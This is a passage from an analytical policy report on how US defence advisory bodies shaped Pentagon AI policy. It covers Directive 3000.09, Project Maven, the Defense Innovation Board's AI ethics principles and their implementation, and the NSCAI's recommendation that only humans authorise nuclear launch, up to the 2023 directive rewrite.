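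A weapon that picks out a ship in this way fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, and a lethal one would need senior review. But the directive does not cover mines, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes of the present version. The board called its weapons "modular torpedoes" in one place and "intelligent mines" in another, and did not discuss how they would be classed under the directive, although that determines whether three senior officials must approve the weapon or none. The first review is not due until formal development, and an experiment with dummy charges might come earlier, so the Navy could have spent much of the $60 million before anyone had to settle the question.

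### What followed, 2016 to 2018

Project Maven is the best-known programme that may have grown out of the study. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work created it on 26 April 2017 with a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team, under the Pentagon's intelligence office, was to use machine learning to sort drone video. It began with six members, and forces fighting Islamic State were soon using its software, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

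The opening sentence of Work's memorandum cites "numerous studies" on the need for more artificial intelligence without naming any. The board's study could well be one of them. The board had complained that analysts still went through surveillance video by hand, and had asked for $80 million over three years to address the problem. But it wanted DARPA and an Air Force laboratory to put the software on the aircraft, so that a drone could send home only what mattered when an enemy was jamming its radio. Maven was first meant to help analysts who already had more video than they could watch. The Department of Defense said the software would begin with 38 classes of objects. It justified the project by the millions of hours of footage that were overwhelming its staff, which was reason enough to start such a project without advice from a board.

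Some of the work was also already under way. Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI On Intel Data* (2017) reported that the team would consolidate existing projects on algorithms for intelligence. Work had also briefed the board in 2015, so he may have influenced the study as much as it influenced him. The evidence shows little more than a match in subject and timing.

The evidence that the board influenced other developments is weaker still. In 2017 the Navy hired two companies to design the Orca, an extra-large undersea drone for laying mines, which resembles the first half of the board's minefield project. In June 2018 the Pentagon opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a central office for AI that loosely resembles the executive committee the board had wanted. Only resemblance and timing connect either development to the board. The board acknowledged that the Navy was already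 exploring parts of another of its projects, the use of undersea drones to clear mines, so a later success there would be little evidence of the board's influence.

The board had put department-wide reform well ahead of any single programme. If its study did help to start Maven, the Pentagon reversed that order by taking up a single programme first.

### The directive before and after Change 1

The Pentagon amended Directive 3000.09 on 8 May 2017, twelve days after Work created Maven. The amendment, called Change 1, was the first opportunity to add anything from the study to the directive.

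Change 1 removed the expiry date from the Department of Defense's text but altered little else. The amended version cites a 2014 instruction on cybersecurity in place of a 2002 directive on "information assurance", and newer editions of the rules on exports, non-lethal weapons and buying weapons. The standard of human judgment, the three approving officials and the tests they must insist on did not change. Scharre later called the 2023 version the first major update since 2012, which implies that he did not consider Change 1 a major update.

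The testing section would have been the natural place for the board's advice. Its rule on retesting a system after any change suits software that engineers update from time to time, but software that learns in the field changes itself, perhaps many times a day. If each of those changes requires a new test, the rule is unworkable, and if not, a weapon could become very different from the version that passed. The board had described this problem eleven months earlier, but Change 1 left the section as it was. The amendment also did not add the permanent record of a machine's reasoning that the board had recommended.

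### Why advice to build needs no new rule

No rule prevented Work from starting Maven with a memorandum, because software that sorts video is not a weapon. He also had people to assign and existing projects to combine. Most of the board's ten projects faced no rule against them either. Even the armed minefield could have gone ahead under the existing directive, with the three officials' approval if they decided it was required. A recommendation to build something needs a willing official and a budget, and it can succeed even if the rest of the department ignores it.

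Advice to restrict autonomy, by contrast, takes effect across the department only if a rule binds every office. If a board recommends that no drone attack a person without an operator's approval, an office that agrees can apply this to its own drones, but other offices can carry on as before. Officials can partly achieve the same result by refusing funding, and the directive's reviewers can reject a particular weapon, but those decisions affect only the programmes that come before them, and later officials can decide otherwise.

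The 2016 study cannot be used to test this second half of the explanation, because none of its 26 recommendations would have the Pentagon refrain from anything. The body of the report comes close in two places, where it says that only humans should be able to change a mission's limits or the rules of engagement, and that drones supporting ground troops need a communications link when lethal force is involved. The board did not make either statement a recommendation.

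The study's advice on testing is a better test of the explanation, because it restrains nobody from using autonomy, yet money alone could not carry it out. The study recommends research into new methods, which a laboratory can do with a grant. It also asks the under secretary for acquisition to "require" certain practices of every programme that depends on software, including early test planning and simulation throughout a system's life. A programme manager who is short of time has good reason to skip these practices unless a rule requires them. The distinction between building and restraining therefore matters less than whether one office can follow the advice alone or everyone has to, including those who would rather not.

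The unchanged directive fits this revised explanation, but it is only moderate evidence that the Pentagon ignored the second part of the advice. The directive already put the under secretary in charge of testing standards for these weapons, and the director of operational testing in charge of developing realistic standards. Either official could have introduced the board's methods in a lower-level document without changing the directive.

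## The Defense Innovation Board's AI principles, from proposal to official policy

The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* had more visible success than the Defense Science Board's 2016 study. The board approved the report on 31 October 2019, and on 21 February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles under the names the board had proposed. The Department of Defense's press release, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, credits the board's recommendations, which is good evidence of their influence. But the Pentagon rewrote the sentence under each heading, in some cases weakening the duty it described.

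### A request after the Google revolt

Defense Secretary Jim Mattis requested the principles in 2018, after some 4,000 Google employees had signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven. Google said it would not renew the contract and promised never to build AI for weapons. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, writes that Pentagon leaders knew they would need Silicon Valley's engineers, feared more such resistance, and wanted to show they took ethics seriously.

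The Pentagon had reasons to adopt AI principles besides the board's proposal. The defence authorization act for 2019 required a senior official to work on ethical and legal policies for AI in military operations, and the Defense Innovation Board described its study in a supporting volume as help with that task. The Pentagon had also promised guiding principles in its 2018 AI strategy. It would therefore probably have published some principles without the board, whose influence lies in their content and wording.

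The study took 15 months. The board held two public listening sessions at universities and three closed meetings with experts, including prize-winning AI researchers, retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control campaigners. The public sent in almost 200 pages of comments. The board also tested the principles against realistic scenarios and current intelligence in a classified session and a table-top exercise. An informal working group of Pentagon officials and some officials from partner countries met 13 times to help. Officials who would have to apply the principles therefore had plenty of chances to object early, which may be why adoption took less than four months.

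### Who sat on the board

GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* describes the board as 16 technologists, while CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown* describes its members as tech leaders and academics. Michael McQuade, vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the report at the public meeting where the members approved it.

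Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) notes that Eric Schmidt, the board's chair, was then a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company. The conflict of interest is fairly obvious. Google's staff had prompted the request for principles by objecting to Maven, and principles that made military work more acceptable to engineers could help Google sell to the Pentagon. Klare mentions Schmidt's past at Alphabet without accusing the board of bias, and sees the report as a middle course that opened the way to wider military use of AI while trying to reassure sceptics. A harsher critic could quote the report's conclusion, where the board denies any intention to "restrict the Department's capabilities".

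These ties are a good reason to read the report with suspicion, but its wording gives that suspicion little support. In several places the board asked for more than the Pentagon would accept.

Morgan Dwyer made a different complaint in CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*. Careful oversight of AI takes time, but the same board had recently urged the Pentagon to maximise speed in software development. Dwyer asked whether the principles would be strict requirements or flexible features, and who in the department would have the power to settle a conflict between safety and speed. The board had left both questions open, writing that some principles may override others depending on context but not who decides.

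### Five principles in two wordings

The table gives the words that changed.

| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings should" exercise judgment and answer for "outcomes" as well as use | "DoD personnel will" exercise judgment "and care"; no mention of outcomes |
| Equitable | "avoid" bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize" bias, whether or not it harms anyone |
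| Traceable | Engineering "sufficiently advanced" for "technical experts" to understand the systems | Systems "developed and deployed" so that "relevant personnel" understand them |
| Reliable | A "domain of use"; "robustness"; "tested and assured" | Defined "uses"; "effectiveness"; "subject to testing and assurance" |
| Governable | Avoid "harm or disruption"; "human or automated disengagement or deactivation"; "escalatory or other behavior" | Avoid "consequences"; "the ability to disengage or deactivate"; "behavior" |

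The department also changed "should" to "will" in all five principles. The board had offered them as a goal for the department to set itself, so the adopted text is firmer than the advice on this point.

The Pentagon changed the "responsible" principle to refer to its own personnel rather than human beings in general. The change is legally sensible, since a secretary's memorandum governs only the department, and it clarifies whose duty it is. But the principle no longer covers the supplier's engineers who train a model, and their choices may affect a weapon's behaviour more than anything the officer using it does.

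The loss of "outcomes" matters more. If targeting software labels a bus as a military lorry and an operator who has followed every procedure approves the strike, the board's wording makes people responsible for the result. The adopted wording makes them responsible for developing, deploying and using the software, and the new word "care" suggests that a careful operator has done what the principle requires. Responsibility for a use arguably includes responsibility for what it causes, but the board listed outcomes separately, presumably because it thought they would otherwise be overlooked.

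Neither wording requires a human in the loop, although Dwyer thought the board's version was meant to. Both rely on the older phrase "appropriate levels" of judgment. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) made the familiar objection that this phrase is open to numerous interpretations.

The change to the "equitable" principle weakens the duty in one respect and broadens it in another. Officials must now minimise bias rather than avoid it, so one who reduces it only a little can claim to have done as much as was practical. But the duty now also covers bias that harms nobody, such as a supply program that consistently underestimates what one base needs.

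The "traceable" principle became stronger when the department adopted it. The board's version describes the general state of an engineering discipline, so no single project could breach it. The adopted version applies to the department's AI capabilities themselves, and the "relevant personnel" who must understand a capability can include a commander who relies on it.

The "Reliable" principle became looser between proposal and policy, with "robustness" replaced by "effectiveness" and "tested" by "subject to testing". Effectiveness is a system's ability to do its job, while robustness is its ability to keep working when conditions change or an enemy interferes. Image software can be very effective in clear weather and useless in fog. "Subject to testing" is looser than "tested" because a system can be subject to testing for years without being tested.

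The dispute over the "governable" principle was about how to shut off systems that misbehave. An earlier draft, which GovCIO Media quoted in its report of the vote, called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" such systems after deployment. Klare reports that some members thought this left too much to chance, so the board specified "human or automated" disengagement. The Pentagon removed those words, and its clause is almost the same as the earlier draft, except that it omits the draft's reference to escalation.

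The practical loss is smaller than it looks, because the board's compromise called for "human or automated" shutdown, which a system with only an automatic cut-out would have satisfied. Neither version guarantees that a person can stop a machine. The board's wording would, however, have required designers to decide whether a person, a mechanism or both could shut the system off, a choice the adopted wording does not mention.

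A larger gap is that both versions cover only systems that behave in unintended ways. If a drone is working as designed and a school bus drives into its search area, the operator may badly want to call the drone off, but the principle does not require the designers to make that possible. Both versions also omit a safeguard that the Arms Control Association had asked the board for, which was that autonomous systems deactivate automatically when they lose contact with their operators.

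Dropping "escalatory" probably has little legal effect, since "unintended behavior" covers escalation. But it removes the one hint that designers and testers should look for escalation in particular. Klare explains that arms control specialists cared most about this principle because a malfunction could worsen a crisis between nuclear powers.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Joint AI Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers adapting the language for the department. According to Navy Times, he said the final text kept "the spirit and intent" of the advice and cited "traceable" as an example of the Pentagon going further than the board.

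His example is sound, and legal tidying can explain "DoD personnel", "will" and the shorter sentence on bias. It doesn't explain well why the Pentagon replaced robustness with effectiveness, because the distinction between them is an engineering one. Lawyers' edits can also change the substance. A careful lawyer would advise removing "outcomes" if a client wanted to promise less. Overall, the Pentagon modified the principles, committing itself more firmly than the board had asked but promising somewhat less.

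### What happened to the twelve recommendations

The board attached 12 recommendations and intended them to apply regardless of which principles the department chose. Most name the office that should act. The table compares the recommendations with the adopted principles and a follow-up memorandum of May 2021. "Ignored" means only that neither text responds to the recommendation.

| Recommendation | Addressee | Response by May 2021 | Outcome |
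|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Formalise the principles in lasting policy | Joint AI Center, then the secretary | Esper's memorandum | Adopted |
| 2. Create a senior AI steering committee | Deputy secretary | A working council of colonels and civilians of similar rank | Modified |
| 3. Build up AI engineering as a discipline | Research and engineering office, service laboratories | Systems engineering when buying AI; work with academia | Modified |
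| 4. Set up AI training programmes | Every part of the department | A plan for developing AI staff | Modified |
| 5. Study AI's effects on competition and deterrence | Policy office, Office of Net Assessment | None | Ignored |
| 6. Fund research on reproducible results | Research and engineering office | None | Ignored |
| 7. Define reliability benchmarks, including comparison with people | Research and engineering office | None | Ignored |
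| 8. Improve testing | Developmental testing office | A testing framework with real-time monitoring | Modified |
| 9. Classify AI uses by risk | Joint AI Center | A general "risk management approach" | Modified |
| 10. Assess how well offices apply the principles | Joint AI Center | The center to assess and report on progress | Modified |
| 11. Start a university research project on AI safety | Research and engineering office, service research offices | None | Ignored |
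| 12. Hold a yearly conference on AI safety | Joint AI Center | None | Ignored |

McQuade had called four of these the most important: the formal response, AI engineering, the risk method and the conference. Only the formal response was kept in full.

The five "ignored" items are all recommendations for research, measurement or meetings. As with the projects in the 2016 study, a research office can pay for such work without a memorandum, so the table is much better evidence about rules than about spending. Finding out whether the work was funded would mean checking budgets.

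Most of the modifications assigned responsibility to someone of lower rank or made the task vaguer. The steering committee would have reported to the deputy secretary and checked that AI projects followed the principles, whereas a colonel on a working council cannot overrule a general who wants to field a system.

The risk classification might have been the most useful of the board's twelve recommendations. The board wanted quick adoption of mature technology where little could go wrong, and more scrutiny where the technology was immature or the possible harm was serious. Without such a scheme, the same five principles apply to payroll software and targeting software, and nobody has to decide how much more testing the targeting software needs.

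In its tenth recommendation, the board wanted the assessment to be part of a review that the 2019 defence act required. The 2021 memorandum kept the assessment but did not mention the act, so senior officials could end the assessment without asking Congress.

### From principles to tasks

According to AI.mil's *The DoD AI Ethical Principles*, Shanahan said at the briefing on the adoption that writing the principles was "the easy part" and implementing them was the hard part. The 2020 text contains very little that an inspector could check. Two requirements are nearly checkable, because someone could ask to see a system's written list of uses or a demonstration of its off switch. But the principles do not name an inspector, a procedure for exceptions or a consequence for a breach. JAIC's *A Closer Look* assigned the Joint AI Center to coordinate implementation, a weaker role than enforcing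 it.

On 26 May 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks issued a memorandum that repeated the five principles as adopted and stated that they apply to all of the department's AI, "of any scale", in warfighting and in business (Department of Defense, 2021). This removed any doubt that the principles covered combat. The Pentagon had cut the mention of combat from the "equitable" principle, although officials had said at the adoption that the principles covered it.

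Hicks added six "tenets" of responsible AI: governance, warfighter trust, the product's life from design to use, requirements, cooperation with outsiders, and workforce. The tenets are as general as the principles, but the memorandum's last page set specific deadlines. Named offices had 14 days to choose representatives for the working council. The council then had 90 days to produce a first implementation plan and 150 days to produce the final one. A report on purchasing was due after 120 days.

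Anyone inside the Pentagon could check whether these duties had been met by seeing whether each document had arrived on time. The council apparently missed its deadline for the final plan, which was due on 23 October 2021, because the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway is dated 2022. But the duties were only to write documents, so a programme manager building a weapon could not have breached them.

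According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 by Congress's auditors, the pathway set out 64 lines of effort and assigned each to a part of the department. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose office replaced the Joint AI Center in 2022, was to write the guidance. The armed services and agencies were to carry out the work and find the people and money for it themselves.

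Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarises GAO's audit, reports that the AI office's own records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as incomplete in April 2026. The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out its role or how often it should meet. Officials blamed other priorities. The department authorised ten posts for responsible AI in 2023, but the AI office had filled only three by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

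The trouble began before the change of administration in 2025. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the AI office was overdue with its AI policy and with the plan for carrying out the department's AI adoption strategy. The delay left other offices unsure of the AI office's role. Training has also moved slowly. A separate GAO recommendation that the Pentagon set a timetable for defining its AI workforce was still open in September 2025, nearly six years after the board asked for training programmes.

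GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered use. Ten projects out of several hundred are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models gave it too little insight into their data and algorithms. The adopted "traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of both, which is hard to gain if the contract does not include the right to see them.

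Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that the tenets were "a memo, right, at the end of the day", not a department instruction. A deputy secretary's written order does bind subordinates, so her description slightly understates the memorandum's force, but it fits how people treat it. When a text consists mostly of aims, an official can fall short of it for years without clearly disobeying anyone.

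Vague terms are part of the problem. To fix this, *A Common Language for Responsible AI* proposes keeping the Pentagon's definitions of "responsible" and "traceable" and adapting the other three terms to the vocabulary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian agency that writes technical standards. For example, "governable" would become "safe". Shared definitions would help testers and suppliers, but someone would still have to set a minimum standard and reject systems that fell short.

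### Are the principles still in force?

As far as public documents show, the AI principles are still official policy. GAO treated them as current in October 2026 and described responsible AI as the Defense Department's way of carrying them out. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 also backs them, though the president has ordered an update. The Pentagon's website files the 2020 press release in a "historical collection", while the Department of the Air Force lists the 2021 memorandum among its AI documents, but web pages are weak evidence either way.

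The most serious challenge came in a memorandum of 9 January, in which Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It neither mentions the five principles nor repeals them. Its section on "responsible AI", under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism", redefines the term. The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and it must use models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. Officials had 180 days to start adding "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services.

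Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy counts responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" to eliminate. This slightly overstates the strategy, which lists testing, certification, contracting and hiring rules as possible blockers and covers responsible AI in a separate section. Techdatorom's *Hegseth Vows to Purge Woke Influences from Military AI Development* (2026) quotes a blunter line from Hegseth's speech three days later: "Gone are the days of equitable AI". "Equitable" is one of the five principles, but a speech does not cancel a memorandum. The principle concerns unintended bias, such as skewed training data that causes software to mistake farmers for fighters, which is a flaw in a weapon regardless of one's views on diversity policy.

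The "any lawful use" clause is also consistent with the principles, because it limits what a supplier may forbid, while the principles concern what the department does. But it reverses the reasoning behind them. In 2018 the Pentagon responded to engineers' objections by asking for ethical commitments that might win them over, whereas in 2026 it refused to buy models whose suppliers restricted their use.

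Two other orders in the January memorandum could do more damage in practice. Hegseth told the chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy, which could mean rewriting the guidance that gives the principles their content without changing the principles. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that do not come from statute. Because the principles are not statutory, the board appears to have the power to grant exceptions to them, even though the 2020 text has no procedure for exceptions.

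The under secretary for research and engineering was to set up that board. Since August 2025 the same official has also supervised the AI office, which previously reported to the deputy secretary. One person therefore oversees both the staff responsible for the principles and the board that can set them aside, which partly answers Dwyer's question about who would choose between safety and speed. The January memorandum steers that official towards speed. It calls for monthly figures on how fast AI projects reach users and states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

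GAO recommended that the working council get a charter and that the department deal with the shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October 2026, and it did not reply when NPR asked for a completion date.

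## The National Security Commission on AI and human control of nuclear launch

The Defense Innovation Board wrote its AI principles for a defence secretary whose staff could reword them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) reported to both the president and Congress, so its advice could also become binding through legislation. Its final report, published in March 2021, recommended that the United States state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. American officials have since repeated the idea in a Pentagon review and at a summit with China, and Congress has enacted a related statement of policy. A Senate committee proposed an outright prohibition in June 2026, but it had not become law by 8 December.

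### A commission that Congress created

Congress set up the commission in the defence authorization act for 2019. Leaders of congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary one. The defence secretary therefore could not pick a friendly majority or decide what question the commission would study, both of which the secretary can do with a Pentagon board.

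Under the act, the commission was to advise the president and Congress on how to "advance the development" of AI for national security, according to NSCAI's *The Final Report*. The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* quotes what appears to be another part of the mandate, covering other countries' military use of AI, the law of war and the risk of escalation. That part gave the commission good reason to discuss nuclear weapons, which neither of the Defense Science Board's studies of autonomy had been asked to consider.

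With its final report, the commission also supplied draft legislation that a congressional committee could copy straight into the yearly defence bill. When a Pentagon board recommends a rule, someone in the department has to turn it into legal language and may weaken it. The draft legislation did not help the nuclear recommendation, which called for a public statement rather than a law.

The commission was independent of the defence secretary, but both its leaders had ties to the Pentagon. The Next Web (2021) names its heads as Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the Defense Innovation Board, and Robert Work, who as deputy secretary could waive the senior review of autonomous weapons. Work had helped to run the Pentagon procedures that the commission judged to be sound.

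### The case against a ban on autonomous weapons

The commission's 2019 interim report already defended autonomous military systems as ethical and essential. Breaking Defense (2019) noted that the commissioners never used the phrase "human in the loop".

The commission set out its final position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 report. It concluded that forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully if a human commander or operator has authorised the use and the weapon is properly designed and tested. It thought the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure this, and saw little evidence that America's competitors had anything as rigorous. It did not support a global ban.

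The commission endorsed the Pentagon's flexible standard for human involvement. It held that human judgment must be part of any decision to take life, but that the kind of involvement could vary with the time available, the setting and the weapon. Just Security points out that the commission also acknowledged a need for tighter human control in towns and cities, where more civilians are present.

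The commission's main argument against a ban was that it would put pressure on countries that follow international law, while Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones". Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban* quotes this from a draft by the commission. The commission also said that nobody yet had the technical means to verify arms control for AI weapons. That is plausible, since a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that does not may differ only in their software. Its other concern was that an ally that joined such a treaty might find it harder to fight alongside American forces.

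The main objection comes from human rights and arms control groups, which doubt that a fully autonomous weapon would reliably obey the laws of war. If they are right, a law-abiding country should not field such weapons, whether or not Russia would cheat on a treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commission replied that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons already have a record of lawful use, and that a treaty would deny their benefits to the United States and its allies.

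That answer works for a defensive gun such as the Navy's Phalanx. It is much weaker for software that learns and that picks out people in a town, because critics dispute whether anyone can test such a weapon properly. The Defense Science Board had warned in 2016 that nobody can test learning software exhaustively. The commission's condition is reasonable, but it assumes that proper testing is possible, which is what critics worry about most.

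Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races", as quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*.

A treaty could also limit autonomous weapons without banning them all. Just Security reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross suggested to the commission that there be strict limits on the types of autonomous weapon and the situations in which forces use them, with people able to supervise the weapons and switch them off. Such limits would leave law-abiding countries with many of the weapons they value, including most missile defences, but would not stop a government that signed the treaty and then cheated.

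### Why the commission wanted a nuclear promise

The commission asked the government to affirm human control of nuclear launch in the Pentagon's next Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, and to press Russia and China for similar statements. It described human control as existing policy, citing a 2020 Pentagon handbook under which only the president can authorise nuclear use. It hoped a public statement would reduce other countries' fear of a surprise attack launched by an American machine.

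The recommendation covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission said in a footnote that AI should help with other parts of nuclear command, such as detecting launches and comparing data from several sensors to rule out false alarms.

The commission rejected a ban on autonomous weapons because Russia and China would probably not comply, but it still wanted both countries to pledge to keep nuclear launch under human control, while conceding that nobody could verify such a pledge. It defended the pledge as a response to a "classic prisoner's dilemma", arguing that countries have less reason to build risky launch systems if they are confident that others are not building them.

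The commission's description fits what game theorists call an assurance game better than it fits a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. A promise that nobody can check can help there, because the main reason to cheat is fear that the other side will. Such a promise does little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Nuclear launch is plausibly an assurance game, since a government has strong reasons of its own not to let a faulty machine start a nuclear war. It has less reason to give up a drone swarm that could win battles. The two positions are therefore compatible, though the commission obscured why by calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

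It did note an exception, which is that some leaders may trust a machine to carry out a launch order more than they trust their officers, and a political agreement would probably not change their minds.

### From a statement to a proposed prohibition

| Step | Whom it binds | Could a later president drop it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Nobody by law; it guides the Pentagon's own staff | Yes, by issuing a new policy |
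| US political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Nobody by law; the final text has no nuclear clause | Yes |
| Understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Nobody by law; it is a political commitment by two leaders | Yes |
| Statement of policy in the NDAA for 2025 | It is law and addresses the US government, but forbids no specific act | No, though a president could neglect it without clearly breaking it |
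| Prohibition in the Senate committee's bill for 2027 | Nobody yet; the Defense Department if enacted | Not once enacted; Congress would have to change it |

The 2022 review went further than the commission had asked. In it, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That wording covers people who interpret warnings and people who carry out orders, as well as the president. The standard is also stricter than the one for conventional weapons, for which Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop.

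There is fairly good evidence that the commission influenced the review, because it had recommended putting the statement there and the next edition contained one. But officials were restating existing policy, so they might have included it anyway. CNAS (2023) called the commitment a valuable first step but not enough, since such commitments depend on time and circumstance. American commanders see little need for AI-controlled nuclear weapons partly because they do not see rivals building them, and that could change.

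The political declaration was a step backwards on human control of nuclear launch. In the first version, of February 2023, the State Department urged countries to keep human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions. It left that sentence out of the version it issued on 9 November 2023. The Congressional Research Service counts 58 states that had endorsed the declaration by late November 2024, but endorsing it does not commit them to human control of nuclear launch. Most of them have no nuclear weapons, and the omission may have made the text easier for them to accept.

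Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This achieved part of what the commission had wanted from China, but the two leaders did not agree on a way to verify compliance, and Russia was not involved. Biden left office two months later, and the understanding does not oblige any successor to repeat it.

Congress put its own statement of policy in the defence authorization act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. Under that policy, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. A president cannot repeal the statement. But an official who connected AI to a launch system could argue that the safeguards were still intact, and the statement provides no test for deciding whether they were.

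The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for 2027 is much more direct. It would prohibit using AI and autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The ban is part of a wider framework for military AI.

The committee's wording is narrower than the 2022 review's because it covers the decision to launch but not the work of informing it. The committee also left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. Software could therefore draw up the list of targets as long as a person decided to launch.

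### Why this advice travelled so far

The Pentagon could follow the nuclear recommendation without changing what it was doing, because it was not asking for a machine that could start a nuclear war. The recommendation did not threaten programme managers' budgets or require commanders to give up weapons. Both groups would have resisted a limit on autonomous drones.

The government could also affirm human control of nuclear launch alone and at no expense, in a document it was going to publish anyway. The commission's other four recommendations on autonomous weapons needed either money or foreign cooperation: talks with Russia and China, common standards with allies, technology to verify arms control, and research on stopping the weapons from spreading. Elsewhere in the report, the commission asked for $32 billion a year in federal funding for AI research, a much harder request.

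Support came from both parties. In 2023 Democratic Senator Ed Markey, Democratic Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and Republican Representative Ken Buck sought a ban like the one now in the Senate bill. In 2026 the committee's Republican majority accepted a framework that largely followed a bill by Democratic Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

The committee approved the whole defence bill by 18 votes to 9, but the vote is a poor measure of opinion on the nuclear clause. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026) lists the nine opponents, all Democrats, including Gillibrand, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly, who had each introduced a bill to restrict military AI.

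The commission deserves less credit for the 2026 clause than for the 2022 review. Five years had passed by then, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the Senate framework to a more recent cause, the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models.

The recommendation succeeded partly because officials already observed the limit it proposed, so its success is weak evidence that they would accept a limit that restricted what they wanted to do.

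### What would make it enforceable

Enacting the Senate committee's prohibition would be the first step toward making the rule enforceable. The law would then prohibit the Pentagon from doing something specific, and Congress's committees and auditors could check whether any launch system can act without a human decision. If they found one, Congress could refuse to fund it. Private citizens would still find it very hard to bring a case to court.

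The Arms Control Association describes the committee's ban as categorical. A related Senate bill would let the defence secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but not its ban on AI that executes a nuclear launch, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. A president might still claim that Congress cannot tell the commander-in-chief how to run nuclear forces, but acting on that claim would mean defying a statute, whereas replacing the 2022 review takes only a new policy document.

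The prohibition is not yet law. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), and a day later the Senate withdrew a motion to take up the committee's bill, BillTrack50 records. Both chambers released versions of the final bill on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that they had not settled all their differences. Negotiators can still drop or reword the June clause, which will bind nobody unless both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law.

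Even if the clause survives, it will be easier to enforce against a machine that launches by itself than against one that gives a president false information. Suppose warning software mistakes a harmless rocket for an attack and other software recommends a response. The president has a few minutes, trusts the software and gives the order. Because a human made the decision, the Pentagon could argue that it had complied with the ban. The 2022 review's wording on "informing" decisions would at least require a person to take part in assessing the warning, but a later president can drop that requirement without Congress's approval.

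## The 2023 rewrite of the American directive

The 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop covered only nuclear weapons. Most conventional weapons with any autonomy stayed under Directive 3000.09, and on 25 January 2023 the Pentagon replaced the 2012 text with a new version. It kept the standard of appropriate human judgment and the senior review. Much of the new wording explains how to get a weapon through that review, though some of it exempts more weapons from it.

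### Why the Pentagon reissued the directive

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, led the work. He joined the Defense Department in April 2022, according to CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), and ran a new office for emerging capabilities within the department's policy branch, which had also written the first directive. In May he told Breaking Defense that a revision was coming. About a month later, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon identifies early focus areas for autonomous weapons policy update* reported that his team would focus on outdated review processes and the department's newer AI initiatives.

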